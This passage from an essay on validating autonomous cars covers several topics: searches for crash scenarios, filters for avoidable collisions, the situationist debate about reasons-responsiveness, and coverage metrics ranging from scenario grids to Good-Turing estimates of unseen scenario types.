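| Cyclist's speed | Smallest allowed gap | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 17.8 m | 4.5 |
| 6 m/s | 15.3 m | 4.0 |
| 7 m/s | 13.1 m | 3.5 |
| 8 m/s | 11.0 m | 3.0 |

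The score falls as the cyclist gets faster, so the search moves to 8 metres per second, the end of the range, and finds no violation. It skips a fault between 6 and 7 metres per second. At 6.4 metres per second and a gap of 14.4 metres, the car would hit the cyclist at a closing speed of 4.6 metres per second, with a robustness of −3.8.

Twenty random speeds would have had a 75% chance of finding the fault, because the faulty band covers a fifteenth of the range. If the band were ten times narrower, the chance would be about one in eight. A guided search needs fewer runs when the score slopes towards the failure, but in this example it slopes away.

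Corso and colleagues say that scores for complex systems generally have many such *local minima*, points where every small change raises the score although a lower score exists elsewhere, and they recommend algorithms that can escape them. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a higher-scoring scenario to keep moving. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of scenarios, combine the lowest-scoring ones and alter the results at random. The *cross-entropy method* draws a batch of scenarios from a probability distribution, keeps those with the lowest scores, fits a new distribution to them and draws again. A first batch of ten speeds would have about an even chance of including one from the faulty band. If it included none, the next batch would concentrate near 8 metres per second, as the simple search did.

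### Any failure, the likeliest failure and the failure rate

Corso and colleagues separate three tasks that testers can set a search. Let $x$ be everything the environment does during a run, $f(x)$ the resulting run and $\psi$ the requirement. Falsification looks for any $x$ whose run violates the requirement, written $f(x) \notin \psi$. *Most-likely failure analysis* looks for the violation with the highest probability,

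$$\arg\max_x \; p(x) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x) \notin \psi.$$

*Failure probability estimation* estimates the overall probability of a violation. Falsification needs no probabilities and can refute a claim that covers every scenario in a range. The other two tasks need a model of how often each disturbance occurs, and their results are only as good as that model.

No car can avoid every possible accident, so Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, look for likely failures rather than arbitrary ones. They simulated a car turning left onto a two-lane road while another vehicle approached. At each 0.18-second step, the other vehicle had a 0.976 probability of driving normally. Otherwise it changed speed moderately (0.01 each for speeding up and slowing down), changed speed sharply (0.001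 each), switched its turn signal (0.001) or changed its mind about turning (0.001). They chose these probabilities for lack of data, and say they should be estimated from real driving.

In one of the crashes the search found, the other vehicle accelerated early in the run. The turning car had calculated from that vehicle's current speed that it could cross in time, and made no allowance for the driver speeding up.

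Suppose one sharp acceleration, with a probability of 0.001, would cause a crash, and so would three moderate ones in a row, with a combined probability of 0.01 cubed, or one in a million. Falsification might return either. *Adaptive stress testing* favours the likelier one by giving the search program a penalty for each disturbance, the negative logarithm of its probability, and a large extra penalty if the run ends without a failure. The penalty is 6.9 for the sharp acceleration, 13.8 for the three moderate ones together, and 0.02 for a step of normal driving. The search program usually learns by trial and error which disturbance to apply in each situation, a technique known as *reinforcement learning*.

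Adaptive stress testing may keep returning variations on one failure. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer wanted the whole range, so they worked backwards from crashes and calculated, for each state of the two vehicles, the probability $v(s)$ that a crash would follow. Their program then picks disturbance $x$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\pi(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\,v(s')}{v(s)},$$

where $s'$ is the state that $x$ leads to. If normal driving has a probability of 0.99 and leads to a crash one time in a thousand, while accelerating has a probability of 0.01 and leads to a crash half the time, the program accelerates the vehicle in 83% of runs instead of 1%. Crashes then appear in proportion to their probability under the model. With 900 possible states per vehicle, two vehicles have 810,000 combinations, but five have about 600 trillion. For five vehicles the researchers therefore solved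 each pair separately and trained a neural network to combine the answers. In both settings they found more failures than the methods they compared, including cross-entropy search.

### A search on a simulated motorway

Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (*Dynasto*, 2026) searched for crashes on a simulated two-lane motorway with two vehicles, the car under test and an opponent that the search controlled. They tested two driving controllers, trained in different environments, that aimed to maintain a high speed without colliding. At each of up to 40 steps, the opponent could change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on.

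They first trained the opponent by reinforcement learning. It earned points for coming closer than a safe distance and 30 points for a crash that their rules classed as valid, and it received a penalty for a crash that broke the rules. They then kept the opponent's recorded actions and used a genetic algorithm to vary the starting positions, lanes and speeds. The controller under test responded afresh in every run.

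With the same number of evaluations, the two stages together found 60% to 70% more valid failures than reinforcement learning alone. They produced about 200 distinct failures per controller. Humeniuk and colleagues described each failure as a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking, and grouped the 200 sequences by similarity into about 12 patterns.

The controllers received the exact positions and speeds of both vehicles, so the crashes came from what they did with correct information, not from missed detections. The simulator is two-dimensional and the controllers are research models, so the counts can't be applied to cars on sale. The search also had no model of how often real drivers behave like the opponent, so 200 failures could represent a common danger or a very rare one.

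### What an empty result is worth

A search that finds no failure is weak evidence that none exists. The cyclist search missed the fault because of its step size. It would also have missed the fault if the testers had fixed the cyclist's speed at 5 metres per second, and neither more tests nor a better algorithm would have helped. A search also finds only violations of the requirement it was given, so a search for collisions would not detect the cyclist's discomfort.

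Different searches can give very different results on the same car. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) used one language model to write traffic scenarios and a more capable one to redirect it whenever progress stalled. On average, 91% of these scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 79% for PAFOT, a genetic algorithm that used the same grid of positions around the car, and 64% for an earlier method based on a language model. A developer who reported only the lowest figure would make the car look safer than one who reported the highest. Reinforcement learning alone also missed many failures of the controllers in *Dynasto*, so reporting only its results would make them look safer too.

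Runs that pass may also come very close to failing. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) presents Foresee, a tool that detects near-misses in completed simulations and makes small changes to the scene at those moments. In the experiments, runs that had passed contained many near-failures, and minimal changes turned many of these into failures. A tester who recorded only that the runs passed would not have known how close they came to failing.

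Developers can also train a car against the search. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes closed-loop adversarial training, which alternates between generating dangerous scenarios and improving the driving software on them. If the search later finds no failures, the car may have become safer in general, or it may have learned to handle only the scenarios this search tends to produce. Testing with a different search helps distinguish these possibilities.

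### Could anyone have avoided it?

A crash that no driver could have prevented is not evidence that the car ignored a reason. Most recent search tools therefore try to filter out such crashes, but their filters differ in ways that change how many crashes count as failures.

Humeniuk and colleagues compare the gap between the vehicles with a safe distance. In their settings, where both vehicles can brake at 5 metres per second squared, the formula for a car that follows another in the same lane becomes

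$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_f^2 - v_l^2}{10} + 0.2\,v_f + 5,$$

with $v_f$ the speed of the car behind and $v_l$ that of the car in front. A crash is invalid if the opponent cut in or braked when the gap was shorter than this, or if it accelerated into the car from behind. Any other crash counts as valid, so the label means that none of three excuses applied, and not that someone has shown what the car should have done.

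The 0.2 in the formula is a reaction time in seconds, which the researchers chose because automated systems reportedly react in around 0.1 seconds. If the controller is travelling at 30 metres per second behind a vehicle travelling at 25, the safe distance is 38.5 metres. With a human reaction time of one second, it would be 62.5 metres. If the opponent cuts in 45 metres ahead and a crash follows, the filter counts the crash as the controller's failure, but a filter based on an attentive human's reaction time would not. The stricter standard seems right for a machine that can react faster than a person, but regulators often ask for less. According to *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024), rules in several parts of the world require automated vehicles to match a careful and competent human driver, although much of the testing literature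 reduces good driving to avoiding collisions.

Ghazal and colleagues use a rougher filter. They look at the last two seconds before the collision and call it avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side or more clear road ahead than

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6.5} + 1.5.$$

This formula ignores reaction time. It counts a car at 14 metres per second with 17 metres of clear road as able to stop, though with a half-second reaction time the car would need almost 24. The filter can also err in the other direction. A car that has followed too closely for a minute may have no way to avoid a crash in the last two seconds, and the filter then counts the collision as unavoidable even though the car created the danger. Ghazal and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the values by judgement and call the result weak evidence of a correctable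 fault. By this measure, 40% of the collisions were avoidable in one of their setups and 80% in the other, which used a different rule to set the speed of the car under test. Raw collision counts would have hidden this difference.

Even an unavoidable crash can be evidence about reasons-responsiveness. When the cyclist pulls out 9 metres ahead, a car that brakes after half a second hits him at 5.2 metres per second, and one that never brakes hits him at 9. Both crash, but only the first responded to him. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) excludes 141 of 3,730 simulated runs because the collision was unavoidable, then checks whether the car made any preventive manoeuvre, such as braking, in the rest. In 546 runs it made none, and 441 of these ended in a collision or a near-miss. Those 441 runs are better evidence of a missing response than collisions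 in which the car braked too late. The researchers could have applied the same check to the 141 runs they excluded.

### What the failures have in common

A single avoidable failure shows that the car does not respond in every scenario of the range. To find out why it failed, testers usually change one detail of the failing scenario at a time until the car passes. In the cyclist example, they could keep the gap at 14.4 metres and lower the cyclist's speed from 6.4 to 6.0 metres per second. The car would then stop 5.1 metres short, even though it would be closing on the cyclist faster. In the failing scenario, then, the car brakes a second later because the cyclist is slightly faster, which is not a reason to delay braking.

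Failures may instead cluster around one reason. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports simulated tests of an automated vehicle in fixed types of situations. The vehicle collided in 56% of 99 cases with a left-turning vehicle, but in none of 36 cases where another vehicle cut in and none of 84 where a stopped vehicle blocked part of its lane. A car like this responds to some road users but misses a particular type of conflict. Even when it avoided a collision, its response was often disproportionate. It over-reacted in 81% of the cut-in cases and stayed too far from the stopped vehicle in 67% of the blocked-lane cases.

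An earlier assessment in the same series, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), tested the driving software Autoware.Universe in 14 types of scenario. The software passed six. It passed when a pedestrian or cyclist crossed at a crosswalk and failed when one crossed elsewhere. The software may respond to crosswalks more than to people. It may instead recognise people but expect them to stay on the kerb, or the scenarios away from crosswalks may leave less time to react. Paired tests would help separate these explanations.

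Testers also need to know how far a failure lies from ordinary driving. Coates and Swenson's scale of distance from the actual situation can be reversed for failures, so that closer failures are more serious. A car that ignores a pedestrian on a clear afternoon has a more serious defect than one that ignores her only when she is behind an overturned lorry in a hailstorm. Adaptive stress testing measures this distance by the probability of the disturbances. The number of failures in a cluster does not measure it, because a search returns to situations where it has already found failures, so a hundred similar crashes may come from a rare situation that the program found early.

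### People who failed under pressure

Philosophers have argued about the same question in people. Psychologists have found that small features of a situation can strongly affect whether someone does the right thing, and *situationists* take such results as a challenge to ordinary beliefs about character and responsibility. *Responsibility and Situationism* (2022), a handbook chapter by Brandon Warmke, reviews the evidence and the replies.

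In Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, researchers told participants to give a "learner" an electric shock for each wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising each time. The learner was an actor and received no shocks, but participants heard recorded screams and banging on the wall, then silence after 330 volts. Of 40 participants, 26 continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

John Darley and Daniel Batson asked seminary students to walk across campus to give a talk, in some cases on the parable of the Good Samaritan. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students who believed they were early, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those who believed they were on time and 10% of those who believed they were late. In another study, 80% of passers-by helped a man with his arm in a cast who had dropped his books, but only 16% did so when a lawnmower was running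 nearby. The lawnmower's noise was no reason to withhold help, whereas being late is at least some reason to hurry.

Warmke says a situation might interfere in three ways, by keeping people from noticing the fact that gives them a reason, from seeing that fact as a reason, or from acting on a reason they recognise. He doubts that the first threatens reasons-responsiveness, since someone who can't see an injured man behind a metal screen has not lost the ability to respond to injured men. Avoidability filters similarly excuse a car for hitting a pedestrian who was hidden until the last moment.

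Several philosophers, including Warmke, give what he calls the *modal* reply. Responsibility requires the capacity to respond to reasons, and people can have a capacity without using it on a given occasion. The students who hurried past would presumably have stopped for a man with an axe in his skull, or a man on fire. Brink, in *Situationism, Responsibility, and Fair Opportunity*, accepts that situations such as the heat of battle can impair the capacity itself, but sees little reason to think the standard experiments do. Herdova and Kearns, whom Warmke also lists as defenders of this reply, hold that situational factors do lower people's reasons-responsiveness but leave enough of it for responsibility, so people under such influences are arguably less responsible than others.

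Warmke himself points out that when a person fails, it is unclear how an observer could tell whether the situation weakened the capacity or only interfered with its use. If people failed very often because of smells and noises, it would also be hard to believe that their capacity was intact.

Sartorio (2018), in *Situations and Responsiveness to Reasons*, identifies a problem with replies that rely on patterns of possible scenarios, which Warmke reports as the problem of what to hold fixed. Imagining a student with plenty of time doesn't show whether a hurried student could respond to reasons. But if everything about the situation stays the same, including the reasons, there is nothing left to vary. Defenders of these replies need a principle for deciding which features to keep. In Warmke's account, Sartorio considers only the actual sequence of events and asks whether the agent was sensitive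 to the reasons present in it. Vargas (2013), in *Situationism and Moral Responsibility*, thinks that situationism threatens reasons-responsiveness accounts, and that meeting the threat means giving up some familiar assumptions about agency. He would test the hurried student only in other hurried situations. Herdova and Kearns reply that the experiments don't justify this departure from Fischer and Ravizza.

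In *Situationism, capacities and culpability* (2022), Piovarchy criticises assessing reduced capacity by appeal to a reasonable person, to imagined alternatives or to how often people generally do wrong. He proposes inferring that a factor has impeded a capacity when this best explains a change in the pattern of responses, and he therefore largely excuses the participants in many of the situationist experiments. In *Situationism and trait-eliciting situations* (2022), he adds that factors such as stress, ambiguity and unfamiliarity make people less able to recognise and respond to many kinds of reason in many settings, which supports the view that these factors weaken a general capacity.

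### An agent that can repeat the experiment

Each seminary student walked past the slumped man once, so the 63% and 10% rates of stopping come from different groups of people, and nobody knows which of the students who hurried past would have stopped if they had been early. Testers can run the same software under both conditions as often as they like. If it yields to a pedestrian in 990 of 1,000 daylight runs and in 400 of 1,000 otherwise identical runs at dusk, the gap can't come from a difference between agents.

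Repeating a test also makes Warmke's difficulty easier to handle. If a program with some randomness stops in 970 of 1,000 repeats of one scenario, that rate measures how reliably it uses whatever capacity it has, though it doesn't determine how many failures are too many.

Sartorio's problem remains because testers must also decide what to hold fixed. The car above yields only 40% of the time at dusk, but 93% of the time overall if one run in ten takes place at dusk. Philosophers have not agreed on a rule for choosing between such figures, but the ODD provides one for approving a car. If a developer promises that the car can drive at dusk, testers should hold dusk fixed and vary the reasons. This is close to Vargas's view, and it suits machines even if Herdova and Kearns are right about people.

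The modal reply does not apply well to autonomous systems. It may be fair to blame a student who would have stopped for a man on fire, because the thought experiment suggests that he could also have helped the man he passed. But a car's success in an extreme case does not protect a pedestrian it fails to notice at dusk.

Piovarchy's method is the most useful of these proposals for testers, because they can produce the patterns of responses it requires. They can test an autonomous car with pedestrians, cyclists, animals and stopped cars, at dusk and in daylight. If the car responds less to all of them at dusk, the best explanation is a general fault, probably in the cameras or the detection software. If it responds less only to pedestrians, the fault is narrower, and the training data may contain too few people at dusk. Testers can then check the explanation by brightening the simulated images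 and seeing whether the responses recover.

The excuse that Piovarchy draws from such an explanation does not apply in testing. Finding that dusk impairs the software may help explain a crash, but it gives no reason to let the car drive at dusk. The developer can improve detection in low light and test the new version. Removing dusk from the ODD would narrow the developer's claims without changing the software.

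## Coverage metrics and what they leave out

A developer who promises that a car can drive at dusk has to show that the tests included enough driving at dusk. Coverage metrics express this as a fraction. The denominator is the number of items testers have listed, such as combinations of speed and distance, types of traffic situation or lines of code, and the numerator is the number of those items that at least one test has exercised. People choose what to list and what counts as exercising an item, and a different choice can raise or lower the fraction without any new tests.

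The safety standard ISO 21448 requires "sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space". According to Betschinske and colleagues, testers still have to argue that their method provides this coverage, for example through their choice of test routes. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) distinguish whether scenarios collected from recorded drives cover the ODD from whether they cover the recordings. Testers who extract every scenario from a month of dry-weather driving cover the recordings completely, but they cover the ODD badly if it includes rain.

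### Cells in a grid

The most direct method divides the range of each parameter into intervals, so that a logical scenario becomes a grid of cells. With $k_i$ intervals for parameter $i$, the coverage is

$$C_{\text{grid}} = \frac{\text{cells that contain at least one test}}{k_1 \times k_2 \times \cdots \times k_n}.$$

In the earlier example, a cyclist riding at 2 to 8 metres per second pulls out to pass a parked van, and the car's software brakes a second late when he rides at 6.2 to 6.6. Testers who don't know about the fault divide the speeds into six intervals of 1 metre per second and run one test in each, always with the smallest gap that an attentive driver could handle. Coverage is 100% whether they test the lower end of each interval, from 2 to 7 metres per second, or the middle, but the car passes every test at the lower ends and fails at 6.5 when they test the middles.

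If they had divided the range into sixty intervals of 0.1 metres per second, the same six tests would have covered 10%. Zhao and colleagues list this arbitrariness among the problems that make coverage less credible as a rule for when to stop testing. Full coverage of a fine grid is also impractical when there are many parameters. Ten parameters with ten values each produce 10 billion cells, and a million tests would cover at most 0.01% of them.

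### Pairs and triples of values

Combinatorial coverage shrinks the denominator by counting combinations of only a few parameters at a time. For $n$ parameters with $k$ values each, taken $t$ at a time, it is

$$C_t = \frac{\text{combinations of } t \text{ values that appear in some test}}{\binom{n}{t}\,k^t}.$$

Ten parameters with ten values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of values, which makes 4,500 in total. One test covers 45 of them, so covering all 4,500 takes at least 100 tests. A standard construction does it in 121, whereas testing every combination of all ten parameters would take 10 billion.

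Tests that cover every pair of parameter values need not include any particular combination of three. Ten parameters with ten values each form 120 triples with 1,000 combinations each, or 120,000 in total. A set of 121 tests can cover every pair, but it includes at most 14,520 of these combinations and so misses at least 87.9% of them. This matters for testing reasons-responsiveness because whether an oncoming van is a sufficient reason to stay behind a cyclist depends at least on the van's distance, the van's speed and the car's own speed. The tests may include every pair of dangerous values without ever including all three together.

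*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) reports that engineers mostly assess coverage one factor at a time, or for interactions of at most two or three factors. The *CARE-Drive* experiment could cover all 120 cells of its grid because it varied only five factors, each with at most five values.

### Tags, situations and conflict types

Other metrics count kinds of situation. People label each scenario with tags such as "cyclist", "junction" or "rain", and the coverage is the share of tags that occur often enough:

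$$C_{\text{tag}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : n_t \ge m\}|}{|T|},$$

where $T$ is the list of tags, $n_t$ is the number of scenarios with tag $t$, and $m$ is the minimum the testers require. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, object that tag-based methods rely heavily on expert knowledge and can't detect a scenario that no tag describes.

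A coverage metric can also use a list of conflict types as its denominator. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from SHRP2, a study that recorded ordinary drivers. The list includes rear-end conflicts, head-on approaches and turns across another vehicle's path. The paper's text gives a total of 95 types, but the counts in its table add up to 96.

People first labelled clips of about ten seconds with the types of conflict they contained. The researchers used these labels to train a vision-language model, which labelled many more clips. They then trained a much smaller model to predict the labels from signals that the car's perception software has already computed. This saves much computing, but it makes the coverage estimate depend on the system under test. If the perception software barely registers a pedestrian at dusk, the small model may also miss the conflict,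 and the scene would not be counted. The researchers acknowledge a related risk that the small model inherits biases from its training labels.

A higher coverage figure doesn't guarantee more useful tests. In *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Franco-Vivo (2025) measured *situation coverage*, or how many of the possible starting configurations the tests have generated. He placed one to five simulated pedestrians beside a 99-metre stretch of two-lane road. Some moved at random, some started to cross when the car came near, and some planned a path that would bring them close to it. A test counted as interesting if a pedestrian entered the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. When that happened, the simulator ended the test and began another.

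When there were few pedestrians, those with more decision-making ability produced more interesting tests but a lower coverage ratio, because the tests ended sooner and the simulator generated fewer situations. A tester who picked pedestrians by coverage alone would have picked the less useful ones.

### Program branches and neurons

Software engineers also measure coverage inside the program. *Statement coverage* is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute, and *branch coverage* is the share of its decisions' possible outcomes that the tests produce. A planner might have one rule: if the centre line is solid or a vehicle is coming, stay behind the cyclist, and otherwise overtake. Two tests with no oncoming vehicle, one with a solid line and one with a broken line, produce both outcomes and give 100% branch coverage, even though the check for oncoming vehicles might not work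 at all.

*Condition coverage* is stricter in one respect, because each condition has to be true in some test and false in another. One test with a solid line and an empty lane, and another with a broken line and an oncoming vehicle, meet this requirement. But the car stays behind the cyclist in both, so the tests never reach the branch in which it overtakes. Neither metric can detect a missing rule. If the program has no statement about police officers who direct traffic, the omission doesn't lower its coverage.

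A neural network has few branches to count, because nearly every input passes through the same calculations. In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold:

$$C_{\text{neuron}} = \frac{|\{\,n \in N : a_n(x) > \theta \text{ for some test input } x\,\}|}{|N|}.$$

Here $N$ is the set of neurons, $a_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$, and $\theta$ is the threshold. Coverage can rise quickly. If each image activated a random 30% of the neurons, ten images would cover $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97%, even if all ten showed a sunny motorway.

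In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage makes tests better. They generated images that increased coverage and found, contrary to their expectations, that higher coverage came with fewer detected defects, less natural images and predictions skewed towards certain classes. It would therefore be a mistake to treat neuron coverage as the neural-network counterpart of branch coverage. An engineer can read a branch as a decision, but a single neuron seldom corresponds to anything a tester could name as a reason.

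### Scenario types as coupons

All these metrics take the list in the denominator as given. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, ask instead whether the list is missing anything. They treat scenario types like the collectable pictures of football players that people buy during a World Cup, where the question is how many pictures a collector must draw at random to own every player. Mathematicians call this the *coupon collector's problem*. The method has four steps:

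1. Sort recorded scenarios into types, such as cut-ins and emergency braking, and work out how often each type occurs.
2. Add a hypothetical type that nobody has seen, with probability $p_{\text{new}}$, and scale the other probabilities down so that they all add up to 1.
3. Simulate drawing scenarios at random until every type has turned up. Repeat this many times, and find the number of draws $S$ that is enough in, say, 95% of the repetitions.
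4. If the recordings contain more than $S$ scenarios and no new type has turned up, treat the list as complete for types at least as common as $p_{\text{new}}$.

When the hypothetical type is much rarer than all the others, the sum is easy to do by hand. The chance of missing it in $S$ draws is $(1 - p_{\text{new}})^S$. For a type that occurs once in 1,000 scenarios, this falls to 5% at

$$S = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995.$$

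Hauer and colleagues got 2,991 from simulations with 15 motorway types and 3,001 with 45. An invented city with 30 types needed about 46,000, because half of its known types were very rare and took longer to collect than the hypothetical type.

Hauer and colleagues give an example in which a developer has recorded 50,000 motorway scenarios. Ruling out, with 99% certainty, a missing type that occurs once in 10,000 scenarios takes 46,561 scenarios, so the developer's list of scenario types passes. Ruling out one that occurs once in 100,000 takes 512,982, so the developer has to keep driving. Hauer and colleagues describe the first result as a 99% probability that no such type exists. The calculation supports only the weaker claim that if such a type existed, the recordings would almost certainly have contained it.

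Even that depends on independent draws from an unchanging distribution. Hauer and colleagues point out that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios found in mountains. Consecutive scenarios from one drive aren't independent, since a car that has just passed a group of cyclists on a Sunday morning is likely to meet another.

They also warn that a recorded scenario may no longer test the same thing after the software changes. In their example, one version of the software changes lanes into a gap between two cars and comes too close to one of them. Another version keeps a larger distance and stays in its lane, so the same scenario no longer contains a lane change. Testers who still count it towards their coverage of lane changes are counting a test of the old mechanism.

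### The chance that the next scenario is new

A list can pass the coupon test and still leave out a lot of traffic. A hundred missing types that each occur once in 20,000 scenarios would together make up 0.5% of all driving, although none of them is as common as one in 10,000. *Good-Turing estimation*, which I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the total probability of everything not yet seen. If $n$ scenarios contain $n_1$ types that occur exactly once, the probability that the next scenario belongs to a new type is roughly

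$$\hat{M} = \frac{n_1}{n}.$$

This is because, if we set aside each scenario in turn, its type is missing from the others only when that type occurs once, so $n_1$ of the $n$ scenarios would have been new. If 10,000 recorded scenarios fall into 45 types, six of which occur once, the estimate is 6/10,000, or 0.06%, which means about one new type in every 1,700 scenarios. The calculation doesn't use the total number of types.

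An estimate of zero doesn't show that nothing is left to find, so testers also need an upper bound. A developer who checks an ordinary bound after every test and stops as soon as it looks low enough will sometimes stop because of a lucky streak. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides a bound that remains valid however often the developer checks it.

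One study sampled from about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, which included 538 kinds of failure, to bound the chance of seeing a new kind. Even getting the bound below 10%, a loose standard, took about 3,000 sessions on average. The bound covers only new kinds of failure, so the agents could go on failing in familiar ways.

Their proofs also show that the method needs the possible outcomes to be countable. Otherwise, testers could go on seeing new outcomes at the same rate forever. If positions and speeds are measured finely enough, concrete traffic scenarios never repeat exactly. Each one is then a type that occurs once, so the formula gives a probability of 1 that the next is new, however many the testers have recorded. Someone has to sort the scenarios into broader types for the formula to give a useful answer.

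The other requirement is that testers draw from the distribution the system will meet in use, or know exactly how the test distribution differs from it so they can reweight the results. Li and colleagues note that if the chance of a new failure could change arbitrarily between draws, past draws would carry no information about the next one. A driving service that expands to another city faces a mild form of this problem.

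Seeing a type once may also not be enough. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) generalises the estimate to the probability of landing in any state with less than a required minimum of data. The unseen part may also shrink very slowly. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if hazards have a *heavy tail*, meaning many kinds that are each very rare, finding enough of them before launch may be too expensive.

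### How many types there are

Roßberg and colleagues tested how much the sorting matters. They cut highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, into three-second scenarios with up to nine vehicles. They trained a neural network to compress each scenario and assign it to one of a fixed number of categories, then applied the coupon method to the result. The table shows how many scenarios they needed for 95% certainty that no category was missing.

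| Categories in use | Hypothetical category occurs once in 1,000 | Hypothetical category occurs once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 |

Their training set contained 9,841 scenarios. By the standard in the middle column, it is complete if the network sorts the scenarios into 64 categories but far from complete with 128. The jump to about 30,000 would be expected if the rarest of the 128 categories held a single scenario, because a category that occurs once in 9,841 scenarios takes about 29,500 draws to find with 95% certainty. Hauer and colleagues had found that the number of types hardly mattered, but their motorway types were all fairly common.

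With fewer categories, a developer needs less data but risks grouping dissimilar scenarios together. Roßberg and colleagues say that no reliable metric exists for choosing the right number. Their figures are also approximate, with standard deviations of around a fifth, because following their formula would have required trillions of simulations. They also balanced the data to include roughly equal numbers of scenarios with left lane changes, right lane changes and no lane change, so the frequencies are not those of a real motorway.

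Mühlenstädt and Bause compare one set of scenes with another instead of computing a single total. They represent each scene as a graph whose nodes are road users and whose links record whether one is following another, alongside it or coming the other way. A program searches each graph for 18 hand-made patterns, such as a vehicle with another ahead and a third alongside. They compared 17,000 scenes from Argoverse 2.0, recorded in six American cities, with 2,050 scenes they generated in the CARLA simulator.

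The patterns covered 62% of the nodes across the recorded and simulated scenes, so more than a third of the road users apparently fitted none of them. Comparing the two sets was more informative than the total. The pattern of a vehicle cutting out of its lane at a junction appeared in 8.2% of the recorded scenes and 0.3% of the simulated ones, while simple following was more common in the simulator, at 42.3% against 31.8%. The simulator also had too few neighbouring vehicles travelling at 12 to 15 metres per second. The paper reports larger gaps for combinations such as following and overtaking, but overtaking isn't one of its 18 patterns, so those figures are hard to interpret.

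Engineers can use results like these to generate the missing scenes. But the method measures coverage against the recordings, so it can't identify scenes missing from both sets.

### Small differences that matter

Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to place similar scenes close together, so that testers can look for regions with many recorded scenes and no simulated ones. They made altered copies of each scene, with slightly different speeds and distances and about a tenth of the links removed, and trained the network to place copies of the same scene together. This is sensible if the aim is to recognise traffic patterns, but some small changes to a scene change what a driver ought to do.

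A car approaches a row of parked vehicles, one of which has a child in the back seat. In one scene her hand is in her lap, and in the other it is on the door handle. Every speed, distance and road user is the same, so the two scenes fall into the same cell of the grid, carry the same tags and produce the same graph. Only the second gives the car a strong reason to slow down or move over. One test of either scene covers the cell, but testers who run only the first learn nothing about the second.

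Many tests can also cover only one reason. Ten gaps, ten cyclist speeds and ten levels of light give 1,000 cells, and all of them test whether the car brakes for a cyclist who pulls out. Those tests are worth running, because a fault like the one at 6.2 to 6.6 metres per second could be in any of the cells. But they are narrow evidence of regular receptivity, because they may show that the car responds to this cyclist in many conditions without showing whether it would respond to the child.

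Two driving scenes can match on every parameter in a coverage metric even if a person in a parked car has a hand on the door handle in only one of them. Testers could add a parameter for this, but they would have to think of it first, and do the same for a driver who glances over her shoulder before pulling out or a ball that rolls between two parked cars. If two scenes give a vehicle different reasons for acting, they must differ physically, but the parameters may not capture that difference, and its size doesn't indicate its importance.

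### Counting reasons instead

The obvious remedy is to put reasons in the denominator. Each entry on such a list would have to state the fact that gives the reason, whose reason it is, which action it favours and when it is strong enough to settle the matter. For an oncoming van, the entry might be that a vehicle less than six seconds away is a sufficient reason, for everyone on the road, to stay behind the cyclist. Testers would count an entry as covered only after a paired test in a situation where no other reason settles what to do:

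$$C_{\text{reasons}} = \frac{\text{reasons with at least one valid paired test}}{\text{reasons on the list}}.$$

For the thirteen kinds of reason in the *CARE-Drive* prompt, that would take up to 26 runs. If each reason is simply present or absent, combinatorial coverage needs only seven well-chosen runs to include every combination of any two reasons. But several reasons would then change between runs, which was also the problem with the comparison of prompts. Covering this denominator therefore takes more than seven runs, and more still if testers vary how strong each reason is.

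Nobody could show that a list of reasons was complete. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) makes the same point about lists of scenarios that experts draw up. Systematic methods can control the gaps and make them visible, but they don't guarantee completeness. Reasons seem harder to list than scenarios, because people have to interpret a scene before they can say which reasons it contains.

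Testers could use Good-Turing estimation to estimate the chance that the next encounter will involve a reason they have not yet recorded. They could ask people to watch recorded drives and write down every reason they notice. If five reasons appeared only once in 1,000 encounters, the chance of a new one in the next encounter would be about 0.5%. But the estimate covers only reasons that the viewers can recognise. If it never occurs to them that a cyclist dislikes being followed, they could watch a hundred such encounters without writing it down, and the estimate would not rise. The method also assumes a stable distribution of reasons, which changes when a legislature passes a new traffic law or a city fills with electric scooters.

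People would also have to agree on which reasons to list. According to *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, it is crucial that all stakeholders accept the coverage criterion. The specialists in the cyclist case could not agree whether safety was a reason to follow the cyclist or to overtake. A list might still be worth writing, because critics can notice that a reason is missing from a published list far more easily than from a grid of speeds and distances.

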